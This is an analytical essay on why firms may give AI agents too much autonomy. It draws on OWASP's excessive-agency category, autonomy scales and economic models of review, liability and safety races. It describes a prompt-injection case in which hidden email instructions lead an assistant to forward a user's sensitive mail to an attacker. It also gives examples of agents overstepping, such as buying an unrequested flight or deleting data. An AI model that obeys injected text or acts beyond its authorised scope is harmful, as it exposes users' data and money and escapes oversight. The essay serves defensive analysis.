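# Corporate incentives and the deployment of AI systems with too much autonomy

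## What is excessive agency, and who decides how much an AI system gets?

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over several steps and takes actions through tools, such as running code, sending messages or making payments. Firms use agents for programming, customer service, purchasing and other office work, and must decide how much autonomy to give them, meaning how much they can do without a person approving or checking each action. More autonomy saves staff time and speeds up the work, but it also lets mistakes take effect before anyone has seen them, sometimes harming people other than those who saved the time. Whether commercial incentives lead firms to grant too much autonomy is a question for both computer security and economics. Computer security recognises "excessive agency" as a fault in a system's design, while in economics the right amount of autonomy depends on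 who pays for the damage.

### How an agent acts

Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply. The model cannot send an email by itself, so a developer gives it a list of tools, each a small piece of software with a name and a set of inputs. When the model's output names a tool and fills in the inputs, the surrounding program runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next step. This repeats until the task is finished or the program stops it. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, gives the example of a user who asks for help baking a chocolate cake that evening. The system works out the ingredients, finds shops that sell them and has them delivered with a recipe.

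An agent is useful because nobody has to write down its steps beforehand, but this also means that unwanted steps may not have been ruled out. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare this problem to what economists call an incomplete contract. No employment contract covers every situation, and neither does any specification of a goal for an AI system. A firm that tells an agent to clear the backlog of complaints has not listed the shortcuts it would object to. What the agent can access through its tools therefore matters at least as much as the wording of the request.

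### Excessive agency as a security fault

The standard definition of excessive agency comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a volunteer body whose ranked lists of software weaknesses many security teams use as a checklist. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines it as the vulnerability that lets a system take damaging actions in response to unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output from a language model. The definition applies whatever the cause of the bad output, such as the model inventing something or an attacker hiding instructions in text that the model reads, a technique known as prompt injection. OWASP assumes that the model will sometimes go wrong and focuses on what it can do when that happens.

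OWASP gives three root causes:

- Excessive functionality: the agent has tools it does not need. A developer wants it to read documents, but the add-on the developer picked can also change and delete them.
- Excessive permissions: the agent's account has wider rights on other systems than the task requires. A tool that only needs to read a database logs in with an identity that can also alter and erase records.
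- Excessive autonomy: nothing checks a high-impact action before it happens. The system deletes a user's files without asking for confirmation.

OWASP's worked example involves all three causes. A personal assistant has access to a user's mailbox so that it can summarise incoming mail, but the add-on the developer chose can also send mail. An attacker sends the user a message with hidden instructions, and the assistant searches the inbox for sensitive information and forwards it to the attacker. Each cause has a separate fix. The developer can remove the surplus function by using an add-on that only reads mail. The developer can limit the assistant's permissions by having it log in with read-only rights, so that the mail service refuses any attempt to send. Or the developer can remove the autonomy by requiring the user to review every draft and press "send" themselves. Limiting how many messages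 the assistant may send per hour would reduce the damage but not prevent the attack.

Any one of the three fixes would stop this theft, but some take more effort than others. The read-only add-on and the read-only login each take some effort to set up once, and the firm gives up nothing it wanted, because summarising mail does not require sending any. Having a person approve each message takes time every day. If the firm later decides that the assistant should also answer customers, the assistant must be able to send mail, so the two read-only fixes no longer apply and only human approval is left. Commercial pressure to skip the safeguard is greatest at this point, and tidier engineering does not remove it.

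OWASP ranked excessive agency sixth on its 2025 list of risks for applications built on language models, and third in the next edition, dated August 3, 2026 (OWASP, 2026). SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists it after prompt injection and disclosure of sensitive information. In OWASP's press release of September 2, Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, calls excessive agency the risk on which expert judgment and the incident record agree most clearly. Some of the rise may come from a change of method. According to the same release, the 2025 list captured what practitioners were seeing, while the 2026 edition tested their views against thousands of real incidents. The ranking also doesn't measure how often agents cause damage.

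### Excessive for whom?

OWASP's test compares what a system can do with what its task needs, but the firm defines the task and may define it in a way that is bad for other people. Economics offers a different test based on externalities, which are costs that a firm's decision imposes on others and that the firm does not bear. Autonomy is socially excessive when a firm grants more of it than it would if it bore all the harm its system may cause. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a conceptual model in which the best share of unreviewed actions depends on the cost of a review and the harm expected without one. A firm that counts only its own losses as harm will choose a larger share than a firm that counts everyone's.

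The two tests can give opposite answers. Suppose a debt-collection firm buys an agent to write and send payment demands without a clerk. The agent can only read account records and send letters, so a security auditor may well pass it. But some of the letters go to people who owe nothing. They lose an afternoon on the telephone, a few pay out of fear, and hardly any sue. If the firm had to compensate all of them, it would bring back a clerk to check letters before they went out. The agent therefore has too much autonomy, even though it has no more agency than its task needs. Now suppose the firm brings back the clerk but leaves the agent with an unused right to delete the firm's own old marketing drafts. The agent then has excessive agency under OWASP's definition, but any loss falls on the firm that chose to run the risk.

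The tests overlap somewhat. OWASP also wants a person to approve "high-impact actions", and an auditor who counts the impact on strangers could fail the debt collector on that ground.

### Who sets the level

Shavit and colleagues divide responsibility among three parties. The model developer trains the model and so sets its general capabilities and default behaviour, including how readily it stops to ask. The deployer builds the model into a working system, connects it to tools and decides which actions need approval. The user starts the system and gives it a goal. Inside a company, the user is usually an employee, who chooses which tasks to hand over and, if the product allows it, whether to confirm each step or let the agent run. One firm can hold several of these roles. A role can also be split between firms, as when a business buys a finished agent from a software vendor and sets the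 permissions on its own accounts.

Shavit and colleagues give the example of a user, not in Japan, who tells an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late for a refund. The developer could have made the model more reliable, and the deployer could have blocked purchases without explicit approval. The user could have kept the purchasing authority, and even the airline could have asked for human consent. Since each of them could have prevented the loss, each can blame the others. Shavit and colleagues want at least one person or company to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm, because otherwise nobody has a reason to take precautions. The deployer has the most direct control, since it can refuse a permission whatever the developer's default is, but a busy firm may leave the default in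 place.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) divides responsibility in a similar way. It recommends that developers build the mechanisms that make an agent pause and ask for human input, and that deployers match the amount of intervention to each action's risk and reversibility. It also recommends giving agents more autonomy as they demonstrate reliability, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default".

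Researchers have published many scales for measuring how much agency an AI system is given. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, base their scale on the role left to the user. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts this scale to grade the agents that companies build for themselves.

| Level | User's role | Division of work | A mail assistant at this level |
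|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user directs everything; the agent acts on command | Drafts a reply when the employee asks for one |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and carry out tasks; the user can take over | Drafts routine replies while the employee writes the difficult ones |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for expertise and preferences | Runs the correspondence and asks how to treat an unusual customer |
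| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only in specified risky situations | Sends replies, but stops for approval before it promises a refund |
| 5 | Observer | The agent has full autonomy; the user can only monitor | Sends everything; the employee can read the log |

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision that a developer can make separately from how capable the system is. Their running example uses the same model and the same tools at every level of autonomy. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to carry out intended actions. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has little agency and much autonomy, while one that has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. If they are right, a firm cannot explain giving a system a lot of autonomy by pointing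 to the technology alone, because a capable agent can still work at level 1.

A system's level of autonomy in use may differ from its level on paper. The design of a level 4 system depends on human review, in which a person checks an action or output before it takes effect. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes approval fatigue, a pattern in which users approve one prompt after another until they stop paying attention to what they are approving. A level 4 system with a fatigued approver operates close to level 5 without anyone having decided that it should.

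### Should anyone build a fully autonomous agent?

Two of the same researchers had earlier taken a firmer position in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025). The paper ranks systems by how much the model controls what a program does, from models whose output has no effect on the program's next step to models that create and run new code. It examines how ceding control to such systems affects fourteen values, including accuracy, privacy, safety and efficiency. Risks to safety, security and privacy rose with autonomy, while for some other values, such as efficiency and assistance to users, both risks and benefits rose. The paper finds no clear benefit and many foreseeable harms at the highest level of autonomy, and concludes that developers should build only systems that keep some human control. As a historical warning, it cites a false alarm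 in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and only human cross-checking exposed the error. The analysis is based on a reading of research papers, product marketing and news reports, so it identifies ways things could go wrong but not how often they do.

The usual reply is that much of the benefit comes from autonomy. Shavit and colleagues give the example of radiology, where a tool that classifies images makes a radiologist slightly faster, while one that also compiled reports and asked patients basic follow-up questions without supervision could free time for many more patients. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that oversight can be expensive and can undermine the main advantage of agents, which is that they operate on their own. Mitchell and colleagues themselves now list the reduced need for human specification among the core benefits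 of agents. The two sides are closer than the title of the 2025 paper suggests, because the paper argues against level 5, the top of the scale. Most business decisions concern the middle, and a firm can't use that argument to decide whether its mail assistant belongs at level 2 or level 4.

### The claim under test

The claim that profit-seeking leads to unsafe autonomy depends on three others: that commercial pressure leads firms to give AI systems more autonomy, that more autonomy reduces checking, and that reduced checking allows harm. Any one of these could be false even if the other two are true, so each needs its own evidence.

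Nearly every firm wants to cut costs, so evidence of commercial pressure has to show that autonomy saves enough to matter and that the people who set permissions feel the pressure. Shavit and colleagues describe one way it could arise. Using a second AI system to monitor the first may double the computing bill, so deployers in competitive markets may cut monitoring to undercut each other on price. This was a prediction without supporting data. Profit can also give firms a reason to limit autonomy. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) cites work by Athey and colleagues from 2020 in which employees stop gathering information once an AI system usually decides. A firm that values that information may leave the decision to people even where the system predicts better.

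Outsiders can often see that a firm has given an AI system more autonomy, but it is hard to tell why. A firm that relaxes its approval rules because an agent has proved reliable is following the advice of the Singapore Consensus. To attribute such a change to commercial pressure, one would want to compare firms that use similar systems under different pressure, or one firm before and after its circumstances changed. Internal records showing who asked for the wider permission, and why, would also help.

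A firm can give an AI system more autonomy without checking it less, for example by replacing individual approvals with spot checks or automatic monitoring. Written policies are weak evidence of how much checking happens, because people who have to approve many actions tend to stop examining them closely. Better measures are the share of actions that a person examined, the time spent on each, and how often the reviewer said no.

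Evidence of harm also needs a comparison. An incident in which an unsupervised agent deleted a database shows that such errors happen, but assessing the harm from autonomy also requires knowing whether a reviewer would have caught the error and how often people made the same mistake when they did the work themselves. Counts of incidents mean little without the number of tasks performed. Judging whether autonomy was excessive in the economic sense also requires knowing who bore the loss, which incident reports seldom include. A firm that loses its own records after giving an agent careless permissions has strong reason not to repeat the mistake, so the incentive problem is worst when someone else bears the loss.

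## Why does it pay a firm to stop checking its AI systems?

Even a firm with no rivals to undercut its prices has reasons to let an AI agent work without review. Approval takes up staff time and delays the agent, so one that could answer a customer at three in the morning has to wait until the approver comes to work. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) describe two further gains from using agents in *The Coasean Singularity?*. An agent can collect and compare many quotes in parallel, and its low cost makes it worth attempting jobs that nobody would have done before. They expect people to use agents even for decisions of similar or lower quality if the savings in cost and effort are large enough. Review reduces all of these gains, and a job worth $1 to the firm is not worth doing if approving it costs $2.

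But a firm that stops checking also lets through errors that a reviewer would have caught. The firm bears some of the damage, through refunds, lost data, legal claims or customers who leave. The rest falls on other people and never appears in the firm's accounts.

### The review rule

Whether review is worth its cost depends on five quantities:

- c, the cost of reviewing one task
- p, the chance that the agent makes an error in that task
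- d, the share of errors that review catches
- L, the loss that an uncaught error causes to everyone affected
- s, the share of that loss that the firm bears

If an AI system makes an error on a task with probability p, a reviewer catches the error with probability d, and an uncaught error causes a loss of L, then reviewing the task prevents an expected loss of p × d × L. Review is worth its cost c to society when p × d × L exceeds c. The firm bears only a share s of the loss, so review is worth the cost to the firm only when s × p × d × L exceeds c. When c lies between these two amounts, the firm saves money by dropping a review that society would want it to keep.

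Here is an invented example. A firm's agent makes changes to customer accounts, and a clerk on $40 an hour takes three minutes to review each change, so c is $2. The agent makes an error in 0.1% of tasks, the clerk catches 60% of errors, and an uncaught error costs $5,000, of which the firm bears 30%. Each review then saves society 0.001 × 0.6 × $5,000, or $3.00, and saves the firm 30% of that, or $0.90. The firm is paying $2 to save 90 cents, so it stops. Over a million tasks the sums look like this:

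| | With review | Without review |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that take effect | 400 | 1,000 |
| Cost of review | $2.0 million | $0 |
| Losses the firm bears | $0.6 million | $1.5 million |
| Total cost to the firm | $2.6 million | $1.5 million |
| Losses other people bear | $1.4 million | $3.5 million |
| Total cost to society | $4.0 million | $5.0 million |

The firm gains $1.1 million by dropping review, and other people lose $2.1 million. This can happen even if nobody at the firm is reckless or mistaken about the error rate.

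A better model does not necessarily remove the conflict. With the other numbers unchanged, the clerk's review stops being worth its cost to the firm once the error rate falls below about 0.22%, but it remains worth its cost to society until the rate falls below about 0.07%. An agent that improves steadily will pass through the range between these rates, where the firm has stopped checking too early.

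The example also assumes that every error costs the same, which makes the firm's choice all or nothing. Suppose instead that an error costs $1,000 in nine tasks out of ten and $41,000 in the tenth, so the average is still $5,000. Reviewing a high-stakes task saves the firm $7.38 and society $24.60, both well above the $2 cost of a review. Reviewing a low-stakes task saves society only 60 cents. The firm would review the risky tenth and skip the rest, which is also what society would want. This removes the conflict in the original example, but only if the firm can tell in advance which tasks are dangerous and the harm from them doesn't fall mainly on outsiders.

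### When the loss is larger than the firm

A judgment-proof firm is one whose assets are too small to pay for the largest harm it could cause, so it would bear only part of that loss. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of a party with $30,000 who faces liability of $100,000. That party treats the accident exactly like one with liability of $30,000, because either would take everything it has.

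Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a firm with assets of $50 million runs an agent connected to its clients' payment systems. Each year there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the agent causes a loss of $1 billion. For $300,000 a year, the firm could employ a team to approve bulk changes, which would halve that chance. The expected loss to society is $1 million a year, so the team would save society $500,000 a year, more than it costs. But the firm can lose at most its $50 million, so its own expected loss is $50,000 a year and the team would save it only $25,000. The firm would need assets of about $600 million before spending the $300,000 made financial sense.

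Shavell distinguishes this failure to take care from a second failure, in which the firm may take up a dangerous activity it should have left alone. His example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. In the payments firm's case, running the agent costs society $800,000 a year in approval staff and expected losses, even with the safeguard. The firm skips the safeguard and counts a cost of only $50,000 a year. If the agent brings in $400,000 a year, the firm will run it, even though society would be better off without it.

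The legal rule makes some difference. Under strict liability a firm pays for any harm it causes, and under negligence it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Shavell found the problem milder under negligence, because a firm that takes enough care owes nothing. His model treats care as effort rather than spending. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn, 2002) found that when care costs money, as reviewers' wages do, the problem is milder under strict liability instead. The payments firm skips the safeguard under either rule, because even if buying it removed all liability, the firm would spend $300,000 to avoid an expected bill of $50,000.

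We can't count on such a firm to insure itself, either. If Shavell's party with $30,000 bought full cover against the $100,000 liability, 70% of the premium would pay for losses it would never have borne. Compulsory insurance and minimum-asset rules, which Shavell (2005) analyses in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, are meant to close this gap in cover.

Small assets matter only when the possible loss exceeds them. A firm worth $50 million can pay for a $5,000 error thousands of times over, so the argument doesn't apply to most routine office work. Large companies can also pay for most accidents, although some put a risky activity into a subsidiary with few assets. When a rich firm bears only a small share of the harm, the usual reason must be that victims do not notice it, cannot trace it or do not sue. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci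 and Mangan distinguish an injurer who cannot pay from one who escapes being caught, whom they call a "disappearing defendant". The firm in the $2 example is the second kind, because it has the money to compensate everyone but never pays for 70% of the loss.

### When doing the work gets cheaper and checking it does not

The review rule uses the costs at one point in time, but those costs are changing. *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, a theoretical paper from February 2026, models the change with two costs for each task.

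The cost to automate is the difficulty of the task divided by the product of computing power and accumulated knowledge, including data that only the firm holds, so doubling computing power halves the cost. The cost to verify is an expert's wage times the feedback time, divided by the expert's experience. Feedback time is how long it takes to find out whether the work was right, which is milliseconds for a program that fails to compile and years for an investment in a start-up. Experience lowers the cost because a practised expert can judge the likely outcome without waiting for it. Computing power does not appear in this formula, so cheaper computing does not lower the cost of human verification.

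A firm automates a task when doing so costs less than paying a person. It can afford to verify the result when verification costs less than its verification budget, the most it is willing to pay for safety on that task. The two tests divide all work into four zones:

| | Verification fits the budget | Verification exceeds the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Agent costs less than a person | Safe Industrial Zone: agents work and people check | Runaway Risk Zone: agents work and nobody can afford to check |
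| Agent costs more than a person | Human Artisan Zone: people work, and others can check them | Pure Tacit Zone: people work, and checking is too expensive |

An example with invented figures shows how a task might move between zones. An employee vets a new supplier for $100. An agent could do it for $120, verifying the agent's work would cost $60, and the firm's verification budget is $40. The task is in the Pure Tacit Zone, so the employee keeps it. Then computing power doubles and the agent's price falls to $60. The agent with verification would cost $120, more than the employee, but the agent alone would save the firm $40. The task has moved into the Runaway Risk Zone, although no one has become worse at checking. If new monitoring tools had also halved the cost of verification to $30, the agent with verification would have cost $90, and the firm could have automated the task safely.

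Verification may even become more expensive, because experts learn by doing the routine work that agents take over. The paper calls this problem the "missing junior loop". In the simplest version of the paper's model, the long-run stock of experience equals practice time divided by the rate at which skill fades. If practice halves and nothing replaces it, experience eventually halves too, and verification costs twice as much at the same wage. Scarce experts' pay can also rise faster than their checking speed, which makes each check more expensive. The experts who remain correct the agents' mistakes, and their corrections become training data that makes automation even cheaper.

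A firm could leave the work in the Runaway Risk Zone to people, but an extension of the model explains why it might use agents without verifying their work. In this extension, the firm chooses its own verification budget to maximise revenue minus the costs of verification, computing and liability. It may have to pay for bad output, which is the total amount of agent work multiplied by the share that nobody reliably verifies and by the degree to which the agents depart from what people intended. For example, 1,000 units of agent work, with 60% unverified and a departure of 10%, produce 60 units of bad output. If the firm pays a high price for each of those units, it raises its verification budget. If it pays nothing, verification only adds expense, and the firm cuts the budget to the lowest feasible level. Unverified deployment becomes "privately rational" in the sense that the firm would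 lose money by checking more, given the liability it actually faces. The price of a bad unit has the same role here as s has in the review rule.

The firm's optimal budget also rises with the number of agents, because more agents mean more exposure to liability. Using more agents therefore doesn't reduce the incentive to check, as long as failures cost the firm money. The paper adds that firms also check too little because checking produces tools, precedents and knowledge about safety that every other deployer can use, while the firm that paid for them captures only a small part of the benefit.

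### What the model assumes

The result depends heavily on humans continuing to do the verification. The paper allows for AI systems that check other AI systems at a cost that falls as computing power grows. But it assumes that the checker shares the blind spots of the system it checks, and it sets a large penalty for the errors they have in common. Shared blind spots are a reasonable worry, but whether the result holds depends on the size of the penalty, which the paper doesn't measure.

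In the invented example, the firm could replace the clerk with an automated checker that costs 5 cents a task and catches only 30% of errors. The checker would save society $1.50 a task, for a net gain of $1.45, compared with $1.00 from the clerk. The firm would adopt it too, since its own share of the saving is 45 cents. Any automated checker at this price that catches more than about 21% of errors does better than the clerk. But if shared blind spots reduce the catch rate to 5%, the checker saves society only 25 cents a task and misses almost all errors. It still covers its cost, so the firm has little reason to remove it, and managers may believe the work has been checked.

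The paper also assumes, in its production function, that agents add to the economy's capacity only to the extent that people can verify their output. But in the $2 example 99.9% of unreviewed tasks are correct, and a firm would be right to count them as useful. The assumption therefore overstates the damage from unverified work wherever agents are reliable. The formula for verification costs also puts a heavy cost on slow work, because it counts the whole period in which an error might lie undetected, even if the active check takes ten minutes. The paper's reason is that the expert remains responsible for the outcome.

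The core model takes wages, verification budgets and the growth of computing power as given. The firm chooses its verification budget only in the later sketch, where the conclusion depends on liability being weak. That is an assumption about the law and about how easily victims can trace harm. A firm that had to pay for all the damage would still find verification expensive, but it would leave more of the unverifiable work to people.

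*Some Simple Economics of AGI* derives these results but does not estimate them. Its diagrams plot illustrative functions, and it does not compare any firm's spending on verification with the losses that followed. It points to two patterns consistent with the results. Early commercial products clustered in chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds. The paper also cites a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, as one would expect if firms were automating junior work. Neither pattern shows that firms deploy agents where checking them is too expensive. Showing that would require data on the verification costs, error rates and liabilities of actual deployments.

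### Managers and reviewers

Within a firm, a salaried employee sets the agent's permissions, and someone else is supposed to check its work. The analysis so far has treated the firm as a single decision-maker with one set of costs and benefits.

Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 that strong rewards for what an employer can measure draw effort away from what it can't. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* applies this result, now standard in the economics of pay, to AI. A manager's monthly figures include the cost per task but not the errors that a reviewer prevented. The paper also cites Mollick's description of "secret cyborgs", employees who use AI covertly to raise their measured output. When employees do this, nobody in management has decided how much autonomy the system should have.

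The problem is worse when losses take time to surface. Suppose the firm in the $2 example bears the entire loss, so review saves it $3 a task and is worth keeping. If only half of the losses come to light while the current manager is in the job, the manager sees a saving of $1.50 and a cost of $2. A manager whose bonus depends on those figures gains by cutting review, even though the owners lose.

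Rare errors also make a bad decision look good for a long time. A small team that handles 500 tasks a year without review has about a 61% chance of a year with no errors. At the payments firm, a manager who cancels the $300,000 safeguard reports the saving at once and has a 99.9% chance of getting through the year without a disaster. Owners can counter this by paying bonuses later or tying them to the quality of controls. How often short-term pay leads managers to cut the review of AI systems is an empirical question.

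The reviewer has incentives too. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models the problem mentioned earlier, in which employees stop gathering information once an AI system usually decides. In the model, the AI's choices are closer to what the organisation wants, but the employee's effort can uncover useful information about the options. When that effort is valuable, the organisation is more likely to leave the decision with the employee, to invest less in making the AI reliable and even to adopt a biased AI.

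An AI that is nearly always right gives people little reason to stay alert, which helps explain that surprising last result. Miller (2020), in an article for Stanford's business school, explains that alertness still matters because AI systems are often worse than people at handling unusual circumstances, such as erratic drivers.

Athey and colleagues model employees who gather information before a decision, whereas reviewers look for errors afterwards. If the same logic holds for reviewers, the catch rate d in the review rule depends on how much authority the firm has already given the agent. In the $2 example, review stops being worth its cost, even to society, once the catch rate falls below 40%. A firm could hand most decisions to the agent, causing its reviewers to lose interest, and then correctly report that review catches too little to justify the expense.

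### When the firm pays for its own mistakes

There is an obvious objection to all of this. A firm whose agent deletes its records loses the records, and a firm whose agent insults customers loses the customers. Nobody has to sue for those losses to count. In the terms of the review rule, s may be much higher than 30%. The $2 example changes as follows:

| Share of the loss the firm bears | What a review saves the firm | Gain or loss to the firm after paying $2 | The firm's choice |
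|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $0.90 | –$1.10 | Drops review |
| 50% | $1.50 | –$0.50 | Drops review |
| Two-thirds | $2.00 | $0 | Indifferent |
| 80% | $2.40 | +$0.40 | Keeps review |
| 100% | $3.00 | +$1.00 | Keeps review |
| 150% | $4.50 | +$2.50 | Keeps review |

In this example, bearing two-thirds of the loss is enough to make the firm keep the clerk. A smaller share would be enough if review were cheaper. At 80 cents a task, the firm would keep the clerk even if it bore only 30% of the loss.

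The last row is possible because customers can punish a firm by more than the harm it did. A bank that loses $5,000 of a client's money may lose the client's business for decades. If review cost $4, such a firm would still do it because it saves the firm $4.50, even though it saves society only $3.00. Some firms therefore give their AI systems less autonomy than would be best for society.

The objection is strong for much ordinary business use. When an agent edits a company's own code or manages its own stock, most of the damage stays inside the company. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* lists among its warnings the 2021 collapse of Zillow Offers, a house-buying business whose pricing model overvalued homes. That failure of verification was costly, but the risk built up on the firm's own balance sheet, so it is evidence that firms misjudge their systems, not that they profit by leaving the losses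 to others.

The objection is much weaker where the people harmed are not customers. Someone who receives a false payment demand from a debt collector is not its customer, so they can't take their business elsewhere. Customers who don't notice an error won't leave over it. If the theory is right, firms should cut review first for tasks whose errors harm non-customers or go unnoticed, and keep it for payroll and their largest accounts. A firm that cuts review equally everywhere has more likely misjudged the risk or found that its agent is reliable.

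Review also tells the firm how often the agent goes wrong, a benefit the rule leaves out. A firm that stops checking entirely stops learning p, and p can change. A good record on past tasks is an imperfect guide to new ones. Hadfield and Koh point out that developers cannot be sure what an agent is optimising, and that training can affect behaviour it was not meant to change. They cite an experiment by Betley and colleagues in which a model trained to write insecure code also suggested that a user with marital troubles hire an assassin.

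A firm can monitor the error rate at little cost by reviewing a sample of tasks. If a clerk who catches 60% of errors reviews about 5,000 tasks and finds no errors, the firm can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%. At $2 per task, the sample costs $10,000 to review, compared with $2 million for a million tasks. Even a firm that bears a modest share of the harm from errors has a reason to pay for such a sample.

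But information is worth paying for only if the firm can act on it. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models a firm that buys an AI system from a vendor and then decides how closely to monitor it. Monitoring produces evidence of harm, which the firm can use to recover some of its losses. The firm monitors more when it bears more of the harm, as the review rule would suggest. It monitors less when switching vendors is expensive, because it can't credibly threaten to leave. The vendor foresees this and does less to prevent harm.

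In a worked example with illustrative parameters, cutting switching costs from 9 to 1 on the model's scale raises monitoring from 0.03 to 0.10 and lowers the probability of harm from 37% to 27%. A firm that has built its work around a system it can't afford to replace can therefore check very little, even if it bears a large part of the damage. Switching costs should reduce checking less when it means approving actions beforehand than when it means monitoring them afterwards, because a reviewer who stops a bad payment saves the money whether or not the firm can change vendors.

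## Does competition make firms less careful or more?

Competition gives a firm another reason to stop reviewing its AI agent's work, because a firm that no longer pays clerks to check can cut its prices or answer faster, and so take customers from a rival that still does. But competition also lets customers switch to a rival if the unreviewed agent causes problems. A simple hypothetical game shows when each effect is stronger.

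### Two firms and one decision

Two firms sell the same service, and each decides whether a person reviews what its agent does. The table gives their quarterly profits in millions of dollars.

| | Rival keeps review | Rival drops review |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps review | Firm 10, rival 10 | Firm 5, rival 13 |
| Firm drops review | Firm 13, rival 5 | Firm 7, rival 7 |

If the rival keeps review, the firm earns 13 by dropping it and 10 by keeping it. If the rival drops review, the firm earns 7 by dropping it too and 5 by keeping it. The firm earns more by dropping review in both cases, and the rival faces the same payoffs, so both drop it and earn 7 each. Each would have earned 10 if both had kept it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the simplest form of a safety race, in which each firm cuts precautions because its rivals do or may.

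The table covers only the two firms. Customers may gain from the lower prices, and strangers may lose from errors nobody catches. The firms' regret therefore doesn't prove they have dropped too much review. Whether they have depends on what a review costs and how much harm it prevents, as it did for a single firm.

Suppose a firm that drops review can expect to pay a penalty, such as damages in court. With a penalty of 4, dropping review earns less than keeping it, whether the rival is careful (9 versus 10) or careless (3 versus 5). Any expected penalty above 3 has this effect, while one below 2 leaves dropping review the better choice in both cases. Between 2 and 3, the market settles with one careful firm and one careless one. At 2.5, for example, dropping review earns more than keeping it against a careful rival (10.5 versus 10) but less against a careless one (4.5 versus 5).

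Customers can impose the penalty too, by moving to the other firm. If business worth 4 leaves a careless firm for a careful one, both firms earn 9 when only one of them drops review. The careless firm would have earned 10 by keeping it. If both had dropped review, either could raise its profit from 7 to 9 by bringing it back. In this case competition makes the firms more careful, because a careless firm loses business to a careful one. A monopolist doesn't face this risk, because its customers have no other firm to move to.

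Penalties deter carelessness only if somebody notices it. A firm's expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If one careless firm in ten gets caught, the penalty has to exceed $30 million to deter a firm that gains $3 million by being careless. For a firm earning $10 million a quarter, $30 million is most of a year's profit. Customers can easily compare prices and response times, but they can rarely see how many of an agent's actions a person has checked.

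The rival may notice cheating even if customers and courts do not. Suppose there is no penalty, but each firm keeps review only as long as the other does, and drops it for good once it finds that the other has cheated. A firm that cheats earns an extra 3 every quarter until the rival finds out, and 3 less than it did before cheating in every quarter after that. If firms value next quarter's profit at 90% of this quarter's, cheating pays only if the rival takes at least seven quarters to find out.

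### Races to build AI

Most formal work on safety races concerns AI developers deciding how fast to build more capable systems. This work goes back to *Racing to the precipice*, a 2013 technical report by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman that *AI & Society* published in 2016. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each has a reason to skimp on safety to finish first. Armstrong and colleagues found that more teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. They were surprised to find that the danger also grows when teams know more about each other.

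In that model, each team makes its decision once. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms adjust their speed continuously and respond to each other. Each firm chooses a speed between zero (pausing) and one (racing). A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed between zero and one. Once the more advanced firm passes the threshold, both firms face a risk of disaster, which generally increases as that firm gets further above it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's.

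The firms can race, or they can "pace", meaning advance no faster than the threshold. The result depends on the effective hazard, a single rate of disaster that summarises the risks of racing. In one of the paper's numerical examples, the threshold moves at half of full speed, each unit of a firm's own capability adds 2 to the growth of its profit, and each unit of its rival's capability subtracts 1.

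- If both firms race instead of pacing, each gains half a unit of extra speed and a net 0.5 in profit growth. When the effective hazard is below 0.5, that gain outweighs the risk, and two firms that start level at the threshold cannot sustain pacing.
- If one firm slows to the safe speed while its rival races, it gives up half a unit of its own speed, which costs it 1 in profit growth. When the hazard is above 1, slowing down for a while pays even against a rival that never slows, so permanent racing by both is no longer an equilibrium.
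- Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and pacing are possible, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

At a hazard of 0.9, two evenly matched firms each earn a discounted total of 0.40 per unit of current profit if both pace, and about 0.34 if both race. But a firm with a small lead earns slightly less if it slows down alone. If it paces until its rival catches up and the race then resumes, it earns 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. Both firms would prefer to pace together, but neither can bring that about just by going first. Faster progress on safety, higher risk and more patient firms all make pacing easier to sustain.

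Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm's new capabilities stay hidden until it deploys them after a fixed delay, so it can race in secret for that long. With the threshold at half speed, a delay of twelve months lets the firm build a lead equal to six months of racing before its rival can react, and it keeps that lead afterwards. If the hazard is high enough, the firms can sustain pacing however long the delay. If it is too low, they can't sustain pacing even when capabilities are visible immediately. In between, they can sustain it only if the delay is short. Secrecy caused the same problem in the two-firm game, where cheating became worthwhile once it stayed hidden for seven quarters.

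Information about a rival's position increases the danger in one model and reduces it in the other. In the first, firms decide only once, so a team can use the information only to judge how much risk to take. In the second, firms can respond later, so each can use it to punish the other for speeding up. The second model is closer to ordinary business, where firms adjust their practices all the time.

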